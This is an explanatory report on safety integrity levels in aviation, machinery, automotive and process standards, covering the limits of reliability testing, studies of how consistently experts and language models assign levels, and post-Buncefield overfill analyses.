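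DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, works with objectives instead of methods. Its levels run from E to A, with A the strictest, and depend on the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft. An objective is something the developer has to show, and the developer may choose how. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their level. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a web guide from a maker of testing tools, counts them:

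| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Independent verification means that someone other than the author checks the item. Another common tally of the last column is three lower at each level from A to D (30, 18, 5 and 2), but the differences between levels are the same. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US aviation regulator that reconstructs the standard's reasoning as a structured argument, lists the 13 objectives that need independent verification at Level B but not at Level C.

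The objectives for the software's high-level requirements, for example, build up from Level D to Level B. At Level D, developers must show that these requirements comply with the requirements for the whole system, trace back to them, and are accurate and consistent. At Level C, developers must also show that the high-level requirements are verifiable and follow the project's standards, and that the algorithms are accurate. At Level B, they must also show that the high-level requirements suit the computer that will run the software.

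Going from Level D to Level C adds 36 objectives, while going from B to A adds only two but extends independent checking to 12 more objectives. Holloway and Graydon conclude that everything separating A from B concerns confidence. Software at both levels has to be correct in the same respects, but people have to be surer that Level A software is correct.

The rules on test coverage show what the extra confidence involves. Suppose one line of code cuts the power to a blade if the guard is open or somebody has pressed the stop button. Level C requires tests that run every statement, and a single test with the guard open does that here. Level B also requires a test in which the power stays on. Neither test has to involve pressing the button, so both could miss a fault in reading it. Level A requires testers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so they must add a third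 test with the guard closed and the button pressed.

IEC 61508 also ties the assessor's independence to the level. An independent person may assess a SIL 1 function, but SIL 4 calls for an independent organisation. The assessor has to judge the safety that the finished function has achieved, which takes considerable work even at modest levels. Keswick counts more than 590 sub-clauses and list items to check in IEC 61511, the version for process plants. He estimates that a competent person needs several weeks just to write the first checklist, and that the assessor has about 35 key documents to read by the time a plant is ready to start, besides drawings and test records. The leader of the assessment must not have worked on the steps under review. If the assessor finds faults, the plant's owner still decides whether to start up.

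### How far testing can go

Testing is the most direct evidence that a function meets its target, and a short calculation shows how much of it a given claim needs. Suppose a function's true probability of failure on demand is *p*. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the PFD is below *p*, testers need a run of successes so long that a function as bad as *p* would complete it at most 5 percent of the time:

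*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is about 3 ÷ p*

For a PFD of 0.001, this gives about 3,000 demands without a failure. A confidence of 99 percent raises the figure to 4.6 ÷ *p*, or 4,600 demands. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, apply the same formula to the limits for all four levels. At 95 percent confidence, the results are:

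| Level | PFD must be below | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

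The same level can be easy to demonstrate for one function and impractical for another. The petrol tank's trip needs a PFD of 0.002, so it must pass 1,500 tests. In service, a demand would occur only once in ten years, so collecting the evidence would take 15,000 years. But engineers can raise the liquid in a test tank whenever they like, and at ten minutes a test they would finish in 250 hours. A speed controller, also SIL 2, has to run for 340 years, or for about four months if the owner can watch 1,000 copies at once.

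If the function fails once in the run and nobody changes it, supporting a claim of a PFD of 0.001 takes about 4,700 demands instead of 3,000. If engineers repair the fault, they have a new program, and the repair may have introduced another fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain high confidence in the repair seems to be another long run without failure.

The calculation also holds only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that testers must notice every failure, and that test inputs must have exactly the same statistical distribution as those in later use. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure, more than three times the figure in the table. They reject this evidence because the new installation will almost certainly receive different sequences of inputs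 from the old ones. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

For the most demanding targets, testing is infeasible even if every condition holds. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system that is allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but they note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

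Some engineers hoped to shorten the wait by fitting a curve to a program's falling failure rate as testers fixed its faults, then using the curve to predict its future reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate had fallen to about one in 1,300 inputs after six repairs. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take much longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

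Faster testing helps some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month in service and testers can run it ten times a second, it could reach the aircraft target in 16 days. A flight control system already takes at least ten inputs a second, so the same test rig would save no time. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini accept in their 2011 follow-up paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that simulation has made far longer test runs feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program marks the answers correctly. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, since what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget.

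### Why the strictest levels rest on process and argument

In place of a demonstrated failure rate, standards accept evidence about how the software was developed. IEC 61508 assigns a failure rate to a safety function but, as Ladkin and Littlewood observe, does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's share of that rate. They think such demonstrations should be routine but know of very few adequate ones. The standard instead recommends development methods. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but concedes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. SIL 4 requires the highest reliability, so testing is least likely to demonstrate it there.

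A good development record supports only a modest claim. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a company that has used one method on *n* earlier products, all of which met their target. With no other information, the chance that the next product will meet it too is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the ten earlier products were truly similar and are known to have succeeded. Only long use of very many copies could show that a product had met a target of one failure in a billion hours.

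Redundancy has a related problem, because experiments do not support the assumption that programs written by separate teams for the same task fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, and both teams tend to get those wrong. If two programs each had a PFD of 0.01 and failed independently, both would fail together on one demand in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written versions are more reliable together than alone, but by much less than this calculation suggests.

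Mathematical proof avoids the long wait because it can cover every input at once. But it applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If that description omits how a worn sensor behaves, the trip can fail even though the proof is valid.

Developers of the most critical software therefore combine several kinds of evidence in an argument, which must justify high confidence in the software before testing begins. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it is as likely as not to run for a million hours without failing. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test, because 1,000 hours without failure barely changes the odds. Nearly all the confidence must come from knowledge of the design and the care that went into it.

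### Whether the prescribed work delivers the target

Critics object that nobody has shown that the care required at each level produces the failure rates listed for it. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly's *Software Safety Arguments* describes the usual practice, in which standards prescribe processes for each level and developers appeal mainly to the standard to show that their software is fit for use. Redmill reports an earlier objection by Lindsay and McDermid that standards that use SILs give little guidance on how to judge whether a product has reached its level.

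In their 2011 follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that following a SIL's practices improves the chances of success. For instance, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following the practices entitles anyone to claim. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *System Safety Practice*, searched the literature and found no published empirical study of how well the methods in use stop software and control systems from contributing to hazards. The 124 practitioners they surveyed generally agreed that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and the memory of past projects.

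Holloway and Graydon report that members of the committee behind DO-178C broadly accepted that nearly all its objectives were needed. But the members agreed little on the reasons, and even less on why a given objective belongs to one level and not another.

The techniques may still work, and some complex software has been extremely dependable in service. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Such a record shows that careful engineering can succeed, but not which of the many practices were responsible or whether a cheaper set would have done as well.

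Defenders of integrity levels can reply that a level is useful even if the failure rate attached to it is unfounded. Rigour costs money, as Redmill notes, and someone has to decide how much each function deserves. An owner with forty safety functions and the budget to examine only five thoroughly should start with those whose failure would do the most harm, and the levels rank the functions in that order. Despite their criticism, Littlewood and Strigini consider it reasonable in principle to demand stricter practices for more critical software.

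This reply is persuasive, but if SIL 3 only means "more carefully made than SIL 2", nobody may enter a probability of failure on demand of 0.001 for a SIL 3 software function in a layer of protection analysis, because there was no evidence for that number. The reply also assumes that the analysts ranked the functions correctly. If they didn't, Holloway and Graydon warn, software that could bring down an aircraft may be rated Level D, which makes its critical errors more likely to remain.

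Littlewood and Strigini suggest a more precise way to interpret process evidence. Good practice aims to remove faults altogether, so evidence of it helps an assessor judge the probability that a program contains no dangerous fault, and only indirectly how often a faulty program fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor is 90 percent sure the trip's software is free of dangerous faults, and that other evidence shows it would fail on at most one demand in 100 if it did contain one. The overall chance of failure on a demand is then at most 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, which is a SIL 3 figure. It rests on two modest claims that a critic can examine separately, and the 90 percent, though still a judgement, is stated explicitly.

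Engineers who can measure a failure rate have good reason to do so even if the standard does not require it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but impractical in others, so standards are unlikely to make it an explicit objective. A developer who only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce the risk. For a trip that needs SIL 2, a few hundred realistic tests could reveal a shortfall that a complete set of process documents would not.

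## Experiments in which analysts rated the same hazards

Researchers can test whether competent analysts assign the same level by giving several of them the same hazards and comparing their answers. The most detailed test is the Nordic study by Malm and colleagues, which is also the source for the comparison of standards above.

### The Nordic round robin

In a round robin, 19 independent assessors rated the same nine faults in mobile work machines, such as loaders and lifting platforms, and 17 rated the same nine hazards around one industrial robot. They rated each case twice, once with the ISO 13849-1 risk graph, which gives a PL, and once with the IEC 62061 scores, which give a SIL. The researchers supplied the hazards and their descriptions, so the assessors only had to choose the ratings. Some answers were missing, which left 299 pairs of levels: 169 for the work machines and 130 for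 the robot.

The assessors typically took about 40 minutes for the analysis, and most had no standards or accident data to consult. The first session was at a Finnish seminar, where six groups of two to four people and two individuals had an hour for the work-machine cases and the discussion. The other assessors of these cases answered by email.

The work-machine cases came from two standards that also suggest a level for each case. The table shows how many assessors chose each PL with the risk graph:

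| Case | None | a | b | c | d | e | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Loader brakes by itself | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | None |
| 2. Bulldozer loses all brakes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 | c |
| 3. Compact machine drives off in neutral | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | b |
| 4. Loader boom moves without a command | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 0 | c |
| 5. Loader loses steering and may hit a vehicle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 2 | e |
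| 6. Loader loses steering away from roads | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 1 | d |
| 7. Boom of a lifting platform sinks slowly | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | c |
| 8. Stabiliser of a lifting platform fails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | d |
| 9. Lifting platform accepts commands from two control panels at once | 0 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 | c |

About a quarter of the 169 ratings match the suggested level exactly, and about two thirds are within one step of it.

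Answers varied most for Case 7, where the 18 responses cover every option from no requirement to PL e. PL e corresponds to SIL 3 and PL a falls below SIL 1, so the assessors at the two ends would permit dangerous failure rates that differ more than a hundredfold. The written description gives little beyond the fact that the boom should hold its position but is moving slowly downwards, so one reader may picture a worker trapped under the boom while another pictures one with plenty of time to step aside.

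The assessors also seldom chose the top or bottom of the scale. Case 1 needs no safety function according to the standard, but 17 of 19 assessors required PL c or d. Case 5 should get PL e, but only two assessors chose it. Cases 5 and 6 describe the same fault in the same kind of loader, except that in case 5 the loader may hit a faster vehicle with several people inside. The standard puts the two cases a level apart, but the assessors rated them almost identically. Malm and colleagues think more information might have brought these answers closer to the standards, and they mention people's known tendency to avoid the ends of a scale.

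That habit cannot explain all the ratings, because the assessors gave the top severity class in 108 of the 166 work-machine ratings that used the IEC 62061 scores. They chose one of the two highest classes for the probability of the hazardous event only twice. The researchers remark that a good analyst can find a fatal scenario for nearly any hazard, though it may be very improbable. An assessor who combines the worst injury with a medium probability will tend to get a medium or fairly high level regardless of the machine.

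### Whether clearer descriptions helped

The researchers scored each description with a standard readability formula and compared the scores with the number of correct answers, meaning those that matched the standard. Descriptions that were easier to read tended to get more correct answers. The correlation was 0.90 for the work machines and ISO 13849-1 and 0.69 for the robot cases, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Malm and colleagues conclude that readability strongly influences whether an analyst finds the correct level with this method.

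This conclusion seems too strong. The 0.90 correlation is based on nine cases, and in three of them the suggested level (none, b or e) was one that assessors rarely chose for any machine. Without those three, the correlation is still about 0.83, but it is based on only six cases. The same people also rated the same descriptions with IEC 62061, and the researchers found no relationship there. If clear writing helped the assessors understand the hazard, it should have helped with both methods.

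A readable description can also lack the facts that an assessor needs. Case 7, which describes a boom that sinks slowly, has an average readability score and is easy to understand, but it doesn't give the boom's height or speed or mention anyone standing underneath. Engineers on a real project can ask for such facts, so an experiment with short descriptions may exaggerate how much they would disagree at work. It may also understate the disagreement, because real teams write their own descriptions, and two teams may describe the same hazard differently.

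### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of cases in which two ratings are the same. To compare the two methods in the round robin, the letters have to be converted to SILs. PL a has no equivalent SIL and counts as SIL 0, meaning no SIL requirement. PL b and c both correspond to SIL 1, PL d to SIL 2, and PL e to SIL 3. Grouped this way, the 299 pairs from both experiments look like this:

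| | No requirement or PL a | PL b or c | PL d | PL e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 0 | **24** | 26 | 5 | 2 | 57 |
| SIL 1 | 3 | **26** | 9 | 1 | 39 |
| SIL 2 | 0 | 70 | **84** | 7 | 161 |
| SIL 3 | 0 | 2 | 22 | **18** | 42 |
| Total | 27 | 124 | 120 | 28 | 299 |

The methods agree in the bold cells, which add up to 152 of 299 cases, or 51 percent.

Some of this agreement would occur even if the two ratings had nothing to do with each other. Assessors chose SIL 2 in 54 percent of cases and PL d in 40 percent, so unrelated ratings would coincide at that level in 0.54 × 0.40, or about 22 percent, of cases. Adding the other three levels gives about 30 percent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the ratings achieve:

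*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.51 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30), or about 0.30, so the agreement between the two methods is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect.

This kappa compares two methods in the hands of the same assessors. It does not measure whether the assessors agree with one another.

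The disagreement between the methods is partly systematic. IEC 62061 gave the stricter result in 97 cases and ISO 13849-1 in 50. In the largest group of mismatches, 68 cases, an assessor arrived at PL c with ISO 13849-1 and SIL 2 with IEC 62061. Much of this is due to the IEC 62061 matrix, which assigns at least SIL 2 to any hazard with the top severity score, however improbable the hazard is. The matrix comes from a method described in *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)*, a report funded by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Malm and colleagues later tried an altered table that produces SIL 1 more often.

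The assessors' ratings of severity and frequency were more stable between the two methods than the levels were. For the work machines, the average severity ratings of the nine cases under the two methods had a correlation of 0.83, and the average frequency ratings had a correlation of 0.82. The average level was also almost the same, 1.63 on the SIL scale with IEC 62061 and 1.64 with ISO 13849-1. The methods still disagreed on about half of the individual cases, so a company that checked only the averages would wrongly conclude that they are interchangeable.

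Such differences are expensive. In a survey for the same study, 61 practitioners estimated that raising an existing control system from SIL 1 or PL c to SIL 2 or PL d would increase costs by about 80 percent on average, though their estimates varied widely.

### How far the assessors agreed with one another

The counts for the nine work-machine cases imply that two assessors picked at random gave the same case the same PL about 33 percent of the time. Two ratings picked at random from all the cases together would match 28 percent of the time, because c and d were so common. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for many raters, is about 0.07. The seven robot cases that needed a safety function give nearly the same result, with 37 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.06. With the IEC 62061 scores, the work-machine assessors agreed slightly more, at 44 percent and a kappa of 0.13.

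These figures are alarming, but kappa gives a disagreement between c and d the same weight as one between a and e. A fairer test would also count ratings one step apart as agreement. Two assessors of the same work machine were within one step of each other about 72 percent of the time, but two ratings drawn at random from across the nine cases would be that close about 67 percent of the time. Knowing which machine an assessor was rating therefore helps little in predicting the PL, even though the researchers chose the cases to cover a range of risks.

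Expertise explained little of the spread. Specialists in work machines assigned lower levels than average (1.37 against 1.64 on the SIL scale), and robot specialists assigned slightly higher ones (1.78 against 1.67). The groups were small and overlapped, and the researchers draw no conclusion about whether specialists are more lenient or stricter.

### No true answer to check against

Assessors can agree on a rating and still be wrong, and nobody knows the true risk of a sinking boom. The researchers compared the ratings for the work machines with examples in standards. These examples are not binding, and a proper risk assessment of a particular machine may justify a different level.

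No standard covered the robot cases, so two people who worked with risk assessments supplied reference answers. They judged that cases 1 and 8 needed no safety function, but seven of the 17 assessors assigned a level to case 1 and six assigned one to case 8. In case 3, somebody closes a door and restarts the robot while a technician is still inside the fence. The two experts chose PL a, apparently because technicians are told to padlock the door open. All 17 assessors chose PL c or higher, and the researchers think the assessors overlooked the padlock. The assessors may instead have doubted that every technician would use it.

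The experts' own ratings with the two methods are also inconsistent, matching in only two of the seven cases. In case 5, where the robot may drop a two-kilogram part on an operator, they chose PL e with one method and SIL 2 with the other, although PL e corresponds to SIL 3.

Because of this, which method looks more accurate depends on the reference. Once the levels are converted to SILs, the assessors' ISO 13849-1 ratings of the work machines match the levels suggested in the standards in 37 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for IEC 62061. For the robot, the ISO 13849-1 ratings match the experts' in 27 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for IEC 62061. IEC 62061 looks accurate for the robot mainly because the assessors using it chose SIL 2 more than any other level, as did the two experts. The standards for work machines, by contrast, mostly suggest levels that correspond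 to SIL 1.

### Expert groups and a driverless pod

In the Nordic study, people with mixed backgrounds worked quickly and often alone. Khastgir and colleagues instead brought together 12 people with experience assessing car safety and let them discuss each rating. Eight identified themselves as functional safety specialists and had taken part in technical committee discussions on ISO 26262. The other four were engineers who applied the standard's principles in their work.

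The participants rated two events involving a small driverless pod, one in which it drives into a pedestrian or cyclist and one in which it brakes for no reason. The pod has a top speed of 25 kilometres an hour and an emergency stop button, but no steering wheel, pedals or safety driver. Each of three groups of four had to agree on severity, exposure and controllability and then derive an ASIL, in four rounds of 25 minutes. The organisers mixed the groups after the first and third rounds but kept the same moderator at each table.

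After the second round, the organisers handed out rules for severity and controllability. The severity rules, for example, set the class from the type of obstacle, the pod's speed and the speed of whatever it hits. The groups gave these results:

| Round | Rules | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
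| 3 | Yes | Three different ratings, up to two steps apart | Three different ratings, up to two steps apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two steps apart | A, A, A |

Before the rules were introduced, ratings of the first event ranged from ASIL A to C in round 1 and from QM to C in round 2. In round 2, one group of specialists rated the event QM, which would have required no special safety work, while two other groups rated it ASIL C. All three groups gave it the highest severity class, S3, so they agreed that someone might well die. The three-step gap came entirely from their ratings of exposure and controllability.

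The rules brought some convergence, but less than the final ratings of A, A, A suggest. Two of the three groups had already chosen A for the braking event before they saw any rules, so the agreement in round 4 was only a small change from round 2. The groups also still disagreed about the inputs, with two rating the severity S1 and the third S2. Under the ISO 26262 table, these severity ratings can give the same ASIL only if the groups' exposure or controllability ratings also differed in a way that cancelled the difference.

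In some respects, the rules increased disagreement. In round 2, the groups had all agreed on the severity of the first event, but with the rules they split between S2 and S3. Controllability ratings became more varied for both events. The groups interpreted the rules differently and made different assumptions about the pod. In their feedback, two groups thought that rules made the process more objective, while the third objected that the rules were open to interpretation.

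Exposure ratings for the first event varied more than those for either of the other two inputs. The researchers had written no rules for rating exposure because they and another set of experts expected almost everyone to choose E4, the highest class. The groups did not change their exposure ratings between rounds 2 and 3, when their membership stayed the same, so each group had a stable view that differed from the others'.

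With only three groups and two events, one group can change the overall result. The experiment also had no comparison group that went through four rounds without rules. By round 4, the participants had discussed the same two events for more than an hour with several different colleagues, and that alone could have brought their ratings closer together. The pod was also an awkward test case, because ISO 26262 defines controllability mainly with a driver in mind, and the pod has none. The results are good evidence that experienced specialists can disagree by several levels, but they don't reliably show how much rules help.

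### Studies of rating scales

Other studies of machine safety had similar results. In *Risk estimation studies in the context of a machine control function* (Hietikko, Malm and Alanen, 2011), different groups estimated the risk for a single safety function, and their estimates differed. Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012) applied 31 rating methods to 20 hazardous situations and found that the estimated risk depended on the method. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's safety regulator, also reported that equivalent inputs did not lead to equivalent outputs and that some methods tended to rate risks higher than others.

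The wording of a scale is one possible cause. Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery* by giving 25 practitioners four scenarios and 11 scales taken from existing methods. The practitioners were safety advisers, maintenance or safety staff in companies, and engineers specialised in machine safety. Each spent about three hours applying the scales to the scenarios in random order. Two of the scales had no known flaw, and the other nine each had a specific one, such as undefined terms, too few levels, or a gap between neighbouring levels.

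Two of the probability scales use "remote" and "improbable" for their two lowest levels, but in opposite orders. On one, "remote" is the lowest level and is not defined. On the other, the lowest level is "improbable", defined as a probability close to zero, and "remote" means unlikely but conceivable. An engineer who moves from one company to another could use the same word for the same hazard and get a different rating.

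Some flaws mattered more than others. Practitioners who found a scale difficult could usually say which flaw made it so. Gauthier and colleagues also conclude that judging the probability of harm is a separate problem, which better wording alone may not solve.

Their study also had no measured risk to use as the correct answer. For each scenario, the researchers instead used the average result of 31 rating methods, which a team of six researchers confirmed. This average is a reasonable consensus, but it would include any error that most of the methods shared.

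Researchers can let raters experience a hazard instead of reading about it. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* (2015) compared 15 controllability experts with 49 untrained people in a driving simulator, using seven scenarios of partly automated driving. A simulator shows every participant the same distances and speeds, so they have to guess much less than they would from a written case. Participants are still judging how critical a situation is, and their judgements may not match how often ordinary drivers would avoid the crash.

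### Language models as raters

Companies could also ask a language model for a rating. A model can rate a case many times at little cost, but its ratings may be consistently higher or lower than those of human experts.

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, tested this on computer security. They wrote 18 questions about a fictional supplier's security practices, together with the supplier's answers. Most answers were reassuring, but some contained gaps. For instance, the supplier had listed only 85 percent of its software and updated the list by hand. Five language models and 50 people with experience in security or IT rated the risk of each answer from 0 to 10. Half the people had at least ten years of experience.

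The models consistently rated the risks lower than both senior and junior people did. The researchers describe this as systematic underestimation, but the supplier is fictional, so there is no true level of risk to compare the ratings with. The models may have given too much weight to the supplier's confident tone, or the people may have been suspicious by habit. Each model rated the questions five times in separate conversations, and the researchers found its answers consistent. This consistency is useful, but it could also mean that a model repeats the same mistake.

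*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to ISO 26262, using real industrial assessments of 3,000 cases in which a car produces drive force that the driver did not ask for. The cases vary in road, weather, speed, traffic and distance, and certified safety engineers had rated them in workshops. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 of the cases, after showing each model three solved examples.

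The models were good at identifying who was at risk but poor at rating the risk. The researchers scored the ratings with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each ASIL, it combines the share of the model's answers at that level that were right with the share of cases at that level that the model found. It then averages the results so that rare levels count as much as common ones. The best score was 0.261 for the ASIL and, for its inputs, 0.514 for severity, 0.318 for exposure and 0.216 for controllability.

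Percentage agreement would have made the models look better. One model matched the engineers' ASIL in 53 percent of cases, the highest figure in the test, but its macro-F1 was only 0.247. Many of the cases are rated QM, so a model that often assigns QM will often be right even if it cannot identify the more dangerous cases.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program with a few fixed rules. For example, it rates severity from the difference in speed and always assigns the highest class if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. They tested each of the nine models with two different prompts. The program beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability and five on the final ASIL, but the best model beat the program on every measure.

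In one case, a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down from 40 kilometres an hour. The engineers rated the event S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C1 for controllability, which gives ASIL B. A model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but chose C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. According to Wu and colleagues, the model focused on how bad the collision would be and did not account for the time the driver had to react. Severity had therefore influenced the controllability rating, which should have been independent of it.

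That error made the requirement too strict. The opposite error is more dangerous, and it became more common when the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. Across all nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases wrongly rated QM rose from 15 to 41 percent. Longer explanations may therefore make ratings less accurate even though they make them look more trustworthy. However, the test covers only one kind of fault, and newer models or better instructions might produce better ratings.

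The low scores also do not show that the models rate worse than people. Two engineers who checked the labels agreed about 90 percent of the time before a senior colleague settled their differences. That agreement looks far higher than in the Nordic study or the pod workshop, but the engineers had trained together on the definitions and difficult cases, and they were reviewing existing ratings. For a fair comparison, a second team of engineers would have to rate the same 1,000 cases without seeing the labels. Their macro-F1 might be far above 0.261, but given how much the specialists disagreed about the pod, it could also be well below what 90 percent agreement suggests.

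## Disagreement in real industrial assessments

The assessors in the Nordic round robin spent about 40 minutes on machines they knew only from short descriptions. A company that assesses its own plant has drawings, maintenance records and staff to question, and it knows that a regulator may read the result. Such assessments can be compared across Britain's fuel depots, because after an explosion in 2005 their owners analysed the same hazard, an overfilled tank, with the same method.

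### The explosion at Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol from a pipeline began to flow into Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates Britain's major-hazard sites, describes two safeguards much like those in the earlier petrol tank example. A gauge showed the petrol level in the control room and triggered alarms, and an independent high-level switch was supposed to close the inlet valves if the level rose too far.

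At 3.05 the next morning, the gauge stuck. Its alarms used the same reading, so they did not sound. The switch did not work either, because its installers had left off the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. They apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering.

By 5.37 the tank was overflowing. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. At 6.01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a firewater pump that probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, but it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. Five companies were later convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

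The gauge had stuck intermittently since August, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractor had dealt with it effectively. An analyst working from the drawings that autumn would have seen a gauge, alarms and an independent trip, and could have given each an acceptably low probability of failure.

The first recommendation in the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) was a systematic assessment of the SILs that such sites need. A task group of regulators and companies suggested layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for these assessments, hoping to make the results more consistent. Depot owners then began sending LOPA studies to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator.

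### Fifteen studies of overfilled tanks

HSE gave 15 of these studies to its laboratory. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail and tabulated the figures from all 15. Consultants had carried out most of the studies.

The highest result was about 180,000 times the lowest. If the alarms and trips did nothing, the accident would happen once in 4.7 million years (2.12 × 10⁻⁷ times a year) according to the lowest result, and once in 26 years (3.8 × 10⁻² times a year) according to the highest.

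For each study, the reviewers also list a gap, which is the tolerable frequency divided by the calculated frequency with the existing protection. The gap is the highest probability of failure on demand that a new safety function may have. A gap of 0.034, for example, means that the function may fail on at most one demand in 29, which is SIL 1. A gap between 0.1 and 1 calls for some improvement, but less than SIL 1 provides. The table compares the gaps with the levels listed as each study's target:

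| What the gap implies | Number of studies | Level recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No shortfall | 3 | None in all three |
| Improvement short of SIL 1 | 5 | SIL 1 in one, SIL 2 in four |
| SIL 1 | 4 | SIL 2 in all four |
| SIL 2 | 2 | SIL 2 in both |
| SIL 3 | 1 | SIL 2 |

Eleven studies ended at SIL 2, one at SIL 1 and three at no SIL. Only five of the recommendations match the calculation. Nine are stricter than it requires, and one is more lenient.

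LOPA looks more consistent in the studies' recommendations than in their calculations. Two studies picked at random recommend the same level 55 percent of the time, but their calculations imply the same level only 19 percent of the time. These percentages are not comparable with the agreement figures from the Nordic experiment, because each study concerns a different site.

### Why the recommendations clustered

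One reason may be deliberate caution. At the depot the reviewers call Company D, the calculation indicated SIL 1, but the consultant recommended an automatic shut-off with a failure probability of 0.005, in the middle of the SIL 2 band. Chambers and colleagues assume that the consultant was allowing for uncertain data and for the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

Company G's calculation indicated SIL 3, but the company first planned improvements without any SIL rating and then settled on SIL 2, so caution cannot explain its choice. Even a trip at the best end of SIL 2, failing once in 1,000 demands, would leave the calculated frequency at almost twice the usual target of once in a million years. The reviewers still found SIL 2 reasonable, because several of the company's inputs looked too pessimistic.

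Owners also had a good idea of what the regulator wanted. Chambers and colleagues mention that HSE preferred SIL-rated automatic shut-off systems wherever possible. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield*, a trade article published five years after the explosion, companies in the two main industry associations agreed, before finishing their assessments, to fit at least SIL 1 protection to every tank in scope. This pressure helps explain why so few studies ended without a SIL, but not why SIL 2 was so much more common than SIL 1.

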